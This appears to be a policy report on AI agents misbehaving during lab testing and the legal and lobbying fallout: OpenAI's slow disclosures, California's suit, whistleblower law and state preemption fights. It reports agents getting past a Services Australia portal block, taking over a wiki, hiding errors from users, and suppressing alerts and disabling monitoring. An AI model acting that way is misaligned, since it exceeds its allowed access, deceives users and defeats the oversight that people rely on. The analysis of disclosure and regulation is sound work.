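The Australian case shows more clearly how long a lab can wait to disclose a breach. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. When a portal run by the agency Services Australia blocked the agent from some information, the agent found a way in and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the break-in.

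OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as companies often do with security flaws.

OpenAI's warning was also delayed because the company emailed it to an inbox for tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for part of the delay too. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until several days later. Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts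 rebuke from Albanese* reported that officials were still unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, two days before Albanese went public.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no sign the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The same delay would have mattered much more if the agent had found a flaw in a hospital's systems, because a criminal could have used it in the meantime.

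OpenAI did not disclose that AI agents had taken over a wiki until outsiders had reconstructed the episode. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the episode only because the wiki kept a public edit history. Outsiders would have no comparable record if an agent misbehaved on a private server.

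### OpenAI's 19 published cases and the 80 losses of control

OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September. It promised to disclose unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use. The rules cover even isolated cases that harmed no one (AFP, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). Any employee can flag a case (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI also said it would publish cases before it had fully fixed the problem.

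The first six reports show why OpenAI needed such rules. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, 114 days before it disclosed them. Long delays continued under the new rules. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that on 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, including two it rated "critical" and had neither found nor disclosed until months after they happened. That brought the published total to 19, most of them from May or June.

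California's lawsuit, filed a month later, alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. That count measures something different from the 19 incidents OpenAI had published, so dividing 19 by 80 doesn't give the share of incidents it disclosed.

OpenAI's 19 cases are examples of misalignment, in which a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. In one, a model wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users. OpenAI had not obviously lost control of the model, so the case may not be among the 80. A published case can also cover many events, as in one report of 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions.

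The 80 incidents may vary just as much in severity. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that the other 79 were like it.

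The gap is still too large to dismiss. If each published case described one loss of control, the 19 cases would leave more than 60 unpublished, and the 27 public disclosures that Xinhua later reported would leave more than 50. The figure of 80 is also higher than the number outside researchers had found themselves, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI could explain the gap by publishing a dated list of the 80 that briefly describes each one and marks those it had already disclosed.

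Even a complete list would include only what OpenAI had noticed. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What California says OpenAI did

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information around the end of that month. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco. This was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

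The first of the state's two legal claims is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its internal policies and continued testing despite having evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

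OpenAI's technical report supports some of this. An alert in June did not stop the run, and the company resumed testing two days after finding a serious breach of its own systems. But whether a statement was misleading depends partly on when OpenAI made it. If the company had promised secure testing in early 2025, it might have had good reason to believe it. The same promise in June 2026 would be much harder to defend, because by then staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

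The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, and warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. This claim seems harder to prove, since the known attacks hit none of these. The complaint also refers to foreign government databases with "sensitive health information". This may mean the Medicare portal, whose contents Australian officials described as not particularly sensitive.

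California wants a judge to stop the alleged practices, take any profits from them, and make OpenAI test its models safely and return money it gained through unfair competition. If a court counted 80 violations and imposed the $2,500 penalty on both OpenAI organisations for each, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer as a violation. An order that let a judge supervise OpenAI's testing would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

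The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details about "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the suit goes ahead, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over more. The case could reveal incidents that OpenAI has not published, although the judge could keep some of the evidence sealed.

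OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to its technical report, the independent assessment and the new reporting rules. OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out, but Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

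OpenAI can also argue that its public products are much safer than the models in its tests. Tom's Guide reported that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the normal ChatGPT setup. Hugging Face and Services Australia, however, were exposed to the models in the tests. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

The suit could also lead labs to publish less, because California based its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. But if states ignored whatever companies admitted, a lab could protect itself from a lawsuit by publicly admitting its failures. A legal duty to report would reduce the incentive to withhold information, because the most candid lab would no longer be the only one supplying evidence against itself.

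### Federal and state inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry. Press reports on 30 September named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies involved. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* groups the inquiry with other official inquiries into the labs' cybersecurity practices, but the FTC's exact questions are not public.

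The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a lab for careless security or for false claims about safety. It can compel companies to hand over documents, but it keeps most of what it collects confidential. It might therefore learn about unpublished incidents without the public hearing of them.

In August, a coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. These investigations can obtain information that a lab would rather keep private, but all of them started after somebody had revealed an incident.

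### Employees who spoke up or lost their jobs

Employees can raise an alarm earlier because they see the alerts and the arguments about them. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information about the incidents to come forward. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety.

The best-known warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon said people in the industry had good reason to believe that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several former employees of AI companies then spoke publicly about their own resignations.

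By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson's criticism carries some weight because outsiders rely heavily on the reports Robinson's team wrote. But a general complaint about culture is much less useful to an investigator than a date, a log or the name of a model.

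OpenAI dismissed three members of staff in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked the dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. Their account alone does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But other employees who believe it may say less to evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them which records to ask for.

### What the law protects

SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers at frontier labs. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

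| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology |
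| **Whom they can tell** | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| **What they can win** | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. This is a strong protection, but it might not cover an engineer who came across a cover-up while working on something else.

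Neither law would have given Coxon or Robinson much protection, because they resigned and made their criticisms public, and neither law covers statements to the public or the press. SB 53 would have protected them if they had reported a specific danger to California's attorney general while still employed, provided their jobs included managing the relevant risks.

Balesni and Korbak's case is harder because outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of people whom staff can safely tell, and the federal bill does not name them either. If they had raised the same concerns with a manager, SB 53 might protect that conversation, provided the concerns were about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. They would then have to show that the conversation had contributed to their dismissal before OpenAI had to prove its reasons.

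Another gap is that neither law lists foreign governments among the recipients of protected reports. If an OpenAI safety researcher had learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August and immediately emailed Services Australia, neither law would have protected the email. The researcher could have reported the breach to California's attorney general, but a leak of aggregate statistics falls far short of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would probably have protected that report only if the researcher reasonably believed that OpenAI had also violated SB 53, for example by making a false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk.

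The federal bill would have made it safer for the researcher to report to Congress or a federal regulator, because it does not require a catastrophic risk. But the researcher would still have had to argue that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial danger or breaking federal law. Legislators could cover such cases directly by protecting staff who warn the owner of a system that their employer's model has broken into it. They could also let staff report to accredited outside evaluators, who would have a duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

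## What the labs have asked lawmakers for

Whether legislators close gaps like these will depend partly on what the labs ask for. Much of the labs' opposition to regulation has been open, in signed letters and registered positions that give their reasons. Critics say the labs call for regulation in public and work against it in private, and there is some truth in this. More often, though, a lab supports regulation in general, resists or narrows a particular bill, and endorses the result once it has passed.

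Evidence about lobbying varies in quality. A company's own letter or draft bill shows what it asked for in writing, but not what its lobbyists said in meetings. Press reports are weaker evidence, especially when they rely on unnamed sources. A trade association's position is the weakest evidence about any one company, because members can disagree with it. For example, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the physics laboratory CERN. In 2024, the alliance favoured a veto of California's SB 1047. Meta probably agreed, since it had raised its own concerns about the bill, but the alliance's position doesn't show what CERN wanted.

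In the table below, "own words" covers a company's documents, public statements and registered positions. A dash means that the company's position is unclear.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (2022 to 2023) | Argued that general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves (own words) | — | Opposed a "high-risk" label for such models (reported) | Lobbied against the rules for such models (reported) | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
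| **SB 1047** (2024) | Opposed (own words) | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs (own words) | Opposed unless amended (own words) | Registered concerns (own words) | Vetoed |
| **SB 53** (2025) | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance (own words); lobbied against the bill (reported) | Supported (official analysis) | — | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed (own words) | Law, after narrowing |
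| **RAISE Act** (2025) | Later said it had supported the law (own words) | Its policy chief criticised the original bill (own words) | Opposed (trade groups only) | Opposed (trade groups only) | Law, after weakening |
| **Moratorium on state AI laws** (2025) | Favoured overriding state laws (reported) | Opposed (own words) | Favoured overriding them, with light federal rules (reported) | Favoured overriding them (reported) | Senate removed it |
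| **EU Code of Practice** (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | In use |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** (2026) | Endorsed on the day of signing (own words) | — | — | — | Law |
| **FRONTIER Act** (2026) | Backed its audit requirement (own words) | Circulated a different draft (own words) | — | — | A sponsor is rewriting it |

### From the EU AI Act to SB 1047

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A month later, a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022 became public. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The draft AI Act attached its heaviest duties to high-risk systems.

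Someone could consistently want licences for much stronger future models and think GPT-3 was fairly harmless. But OpenAI's argument covered general-purpose models as a class, so it would have kept the label off the stronger ones too.

Google DeepMind similarly argued that the law should target downstream applications, the products that other companies build on a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Under that approach, if a hospital used a general-purpose model to decide which patients to see first, the duties would have fallen mainly on the hospital or its software supplier. The final act also put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but it did not class every such model as high-risk.

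SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans, and would have let California sue over serious failures. Google told legislators it opposed the bill unless they amended it, arguing that it would burden developers and that separate state rules would fragment regulation. OpenAI also opposed it and said Congress should deal with these risks, which fits Altman's request for a federal agency. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

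Anthropic said it would support the bill if it were amended, and legislators adopted some of the company's suggestions, which weakened parts of the bill. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. This helped the bill more than Google's position did, although a lab can greatly weaken a bill by asking for amendments without opposing it.

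In their letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote at length about the bill but said little about its whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Google declined to comment on the protections. A company that objected only to the liability rules could easily have endorsed the protections separately.

Trade groups went further than some of their members. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* reports that Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others called the amended bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" and asked for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model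 was used in high-risk settings.

### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta stated its opposition openly, so it is hard to accuse it of saying one thing and doing another here.

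OpenAI then tried to use its signature on the EU Code to reduce its duties in California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a lab as compliant with state requirements if it signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and already worked with CAISI, the federal testing office.

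Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that duplicate rules would waste effort, that states lack access to the sensitive information some tests require, and that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws. These are fair points about testing, but they are much weaker reasons to excuse a lab from publishing its safety rules and following them, since a lab can do both without classified information.

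The proposal would also have left a gap in enforcement. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the EU could not fine companies under the AI Act until August. If OpenAI had violated its published framework that spring, California might have had to treat it as compliant even though the EU could not yet fine it.

OpenAI (2025) published its case the day after the letter's date, warning of a patchwork of state rules. The final law, SB 53, gave the company only a small part of what it wanted. California can accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but labs that sign the EU Code must still comply with SB 53.

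Legislators did narrow SB 53 in other ways before it passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several amendments:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of safety incident came to count only if they caused actual harm.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use moved out of public view, and the state now receives confidential summaries.
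- Companies gained a defence for false statements that they made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

All these changes favour the labs, but that doesn't prove that any particular lab asked for them. Anthropic is the only lab the analysis names as a supporter. Two of the changes mattered a good deal in 2026, when models in testing broke into outside systems without injuring anyone.

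In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "has supported" SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025. OpenAI's statement may be accurate about the finished law, but it is misleading about what the company did while legislators were still writing it.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path, though the evidence about the labs is less direct. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed it, and Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the original version. Governor Hochul then persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future supported the final law but still opposed Alex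 Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed for a tougher one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the PAC's donors. His donation is evidence of his own preferences but only indirect evidence of OpenAI's.

### Preemption and the patchwork of state laws

The labs have disagreed most clearly over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban, which could leave nobody overseeing it. He asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured preemption in some form, but Google wanted light federal rules to go with it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

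The companies mainly argue that conflicting state rules would be expensive and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion (94%) of that is extra tax revenue that the economist attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much that costs.

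The bill count also exaggerates the problem for frontier labs, because it covers AI laws of every kind. By July 2026, OpenAI listed frontier safety laws in three states, California, New York and Illinois, and described the laws as aligned. Where the rules differ, they often do not conflict. California usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York will allow 72 hours, so a lab that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

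A failed Utah bill is further evidence that states were copying one another, since it used California's compute threshold, revenue threshold and usual reporting deadline. But the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in a draft federal bill, fearing that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

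The effect of a federal law on state rules depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required labs to report incidents within 15 days and California later adopted the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel recommended. California's deadline would stand if the federal law set a floor, but a ceiling would void it and let labs take the full 15 days in every state.

As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, making the federal rules close to a maximum. Under the revised version that Lori Trahan outlined on 19 November, more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a federal minimum at all, since companies would still face stricter rules in some states. Frontier labs that want one set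 of rules must also decide whether to accept a federal minimum.

### OpenAI's shift on audits

OpenAI's requests changed quickly in 2026. In April, it supported Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless might therefore have escaped liability by publishing the required reports.

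By June, OpenAI was promoting a strategy it called "reverse federalism", in which states would pass similar laws until they amounted to a national standard, and Congress would then adopt it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its plan the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

A month later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the three state laws, including Illinois's requirement for independent audits. But he warned against "policy creep" and said states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews. His position would let states copy one another's laws but leave them little room to experiment.

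The Hugging Face attack became public the following week. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. By then, OpenAI had introduced its own monitoring and security measures at considerable cost.

On 9 September, Lehane endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Both had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed them the same day (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), so the endorsement could have had little influence on either. OpenAI acted sooner on SB 1119, a child-safety bill, sending Newsom a letter of support on 28 August.

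Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That reason is believable, since OpenAI had determined in August that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, but it doesn't explain why the company waited until the bills had passed. The two laws also don't require any lab to hire an auditor, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed both bills, arguing that California should not create its own audit regime while national and international standards were developing.

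In the same post, Lehane called for labs to give "prompt written notice" when a model in development breaks into another organisation's systems. By then, OpenAI had known for at least four weeks that one of its agents had got into the Australian Medicare portal. It emailed the agency responsible for the portal the day after the post.

On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported a federal mandate of this kind. This step was more significant than OpenAI's previous one because a compulsory federal audit would bind the company, unlike the California bills, and because it announced its support while Congress could still change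 the text.

OpenAI has wanted a single national standard in both 2025 and 2026, but it has changed its position on how demanding that standard should be and how much it will accept from states in the meantime. In September, Lehane wrote that harmonising state laws did not mean freezing their requirements, a clear change of tone from July. He did not say whether states could still set stricter requirements once Congress had acted.

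### Anthropic's June framework and October draft

Anthropic set out its position on preemption most fully in *Advanced AI Framework* in June (Anthropic, 2026). It said Congress should not override state law unless it passed a rigorous federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, the override should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators.

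On 16 October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. The bill would have created the limited power to block models and overridden state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. The evidence for this request is unusually good because the text is public and Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

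Anthropic had allowed for overriding some state laws in June, so a willingness to do so does not by itself contradict the framework. The draft is consistent with the framework only if its federal rules are strong enough to meet the condition. The comparison below uses the framework, the reported contents of the draft, and an explanation from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team.

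| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Government publishes standards and explores licensing; it could also assign evaluators at random | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves |
| **Grounds for stopping a model** | Options include a significant risk of catastrophe, or an evaluation that is missing or inadequate | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |
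| **Who can stop it** | An agency directly, or a court at the agency's request | A court, at Commerce's request |
| **Internal use** | Risk reports cover substantially riskier internal models; the blocking options focus on deployed ones | A court can halt it |
| **Lawsuits under state law** | Continue, and complying with federal rules gives no protection | State common law on liability continues, according to Cimino |

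The draft's provisions on evaluators and on the grounds for stopping a model don't meet Anthropic's own condition for preempting state law. Anthropic's framework offered a range of enforcement options, including a lighter system that relied on courts, but Anthropic had made preemption conditional on matching the strongest measures. Choosing the lighter ones should therefore have meant leaving state law alone. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Alex Bores making the same criticism.

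The draft was stronger than the framework in some respects. Besides letting a court halt internal use, it would have required labs to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. SB 53 probably did not require such a report for the Hugging Face attack. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI preferred some of the draft's provisions on auditors' access over the FRONTIER Act's.

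He was much less happy about the lack of licensing. Without it, he argued, auditors would compete to offer labs the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft would also have stopped states from filling that gap by overriding their rules on outside evaluation.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to a clause that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. If he read it correctly, the clause could have limited cases like California's suit against OpenAI, in which the state wants a judge to restrict unsafe testing. He thought the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks than existing law does.

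Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's reply at length. Cimino said lawmakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit regulation at the state or federal level. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic in June.

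This is a reasonable account of how bills get written, since a company that wants a law has to make concessions to its opponents. But negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic opened with less than it had publicly requested four months earlier. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company would settle for even weaker terms.

Critics disagree about the motive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its concern for safety. Bullock suggested, more charitably, that a lab might reasonably want to limit the shutdown power if it did not trust the executive branch to use it fairly. The June suspension gave Anthropic good reason for such distrust. Both explanations fit the text of the draft, and both may be true.

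Anthropic told lawmakers within days that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

By the end of November, Anthropic's public position was stricter than both its June position and its October draft. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for federal legislation, including mandatory testing and a power to block training as well as deployment. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable even when they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).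 Letting states exceed federal requirements is incompatible with the October draft, which would have voided stricter state rules on three subjects. That draft had also ignored the condition Anthropic attached to its position in June. The next bill text Anthropic gives lawmakers will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay is.

### Whether regulation protects the big labs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. People usually suspect companies of wanting weak rules, but a large company may also favour demanding ones if smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, accuses OpenAI of building a "regulatory moat" of this kind.

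Suppose every covered lab had to spend $10 million a year on monitoring staff, audits and reports. That would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. OpenAI made the same point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, applied the argument to OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might both protect established labs and be necessary.

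The thresholds the labs propose are the best evidence against this charge. OpenAI wants federal safety rules to apply to a handful of well-funded labs and not to start-ups. Anthropic's framework would cover a company only if it trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most demanding assessments for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also resisted SB 1047, which could have burdened their rivals.

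Exemptions don't fully solve the problem, because a start-up that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold and may then have to compete with larger labs for a small number of qualified auditors. If those auditors were booked for months, an established lab with a standing contract could keep releasing models while the start-up waited. The FRONTIER Act would have federal officials check the auditor market every year for shortages and barriers to entry, which should help if Congress acts on what they find.

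Other evidence also suggests that the industry has kept rules weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. California State Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Such a law changes little for the leading labs, which already do most of what it requires, and it may satisfy legislators who would otherwise have demanded more.

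That pattern does not prove regulatory capture. Legislators may copy existing practice because they know companies can do it, and Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047. But the labs and their trade groups did push in the direction the laws took, and OpenAI called the narrower laws essential while warning states against adding to them.

A lab's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would burden that lab more than its rivals. Anthropic's proposal to set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, instead of California's 10^26, may meet this test. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, so the lower one could cover models that the state's law now misses. But labs usually keep their computing totals secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the change would burden Anthropic's rivals less. OpenAI's endorsement of the California audit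 bills does not meet the test, because neither bill requires OpenAI to do anything. Its support for compulsory federal audits falls in between, because they would impose real duties on OpenAI but also on its largest competitors.

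## Lobbying and election money and how much of it is disclosed

The labs and their executives also spend money to influence lawmakers. Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying and super PACs to name their donors. But companies don't have to disclose what they asked for, and political nonprofits can keep their donors secret. Registered lobbying is also the smaller part of the spending. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to an advocacy nonprofit, about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

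### What the labs report spending on lobbying

Most of the federal lobbying figures below for the first half of 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI come from the watchdog Issue One, via Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. A dash marks a missing figure.

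| | All of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | — |
| **Google** | — | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | — |
| **Microsoft** | — | $2.6 million | $2.69 million | — |
| **Anthropic** | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | $2.11 million |
| **OpenAI** | Just under $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

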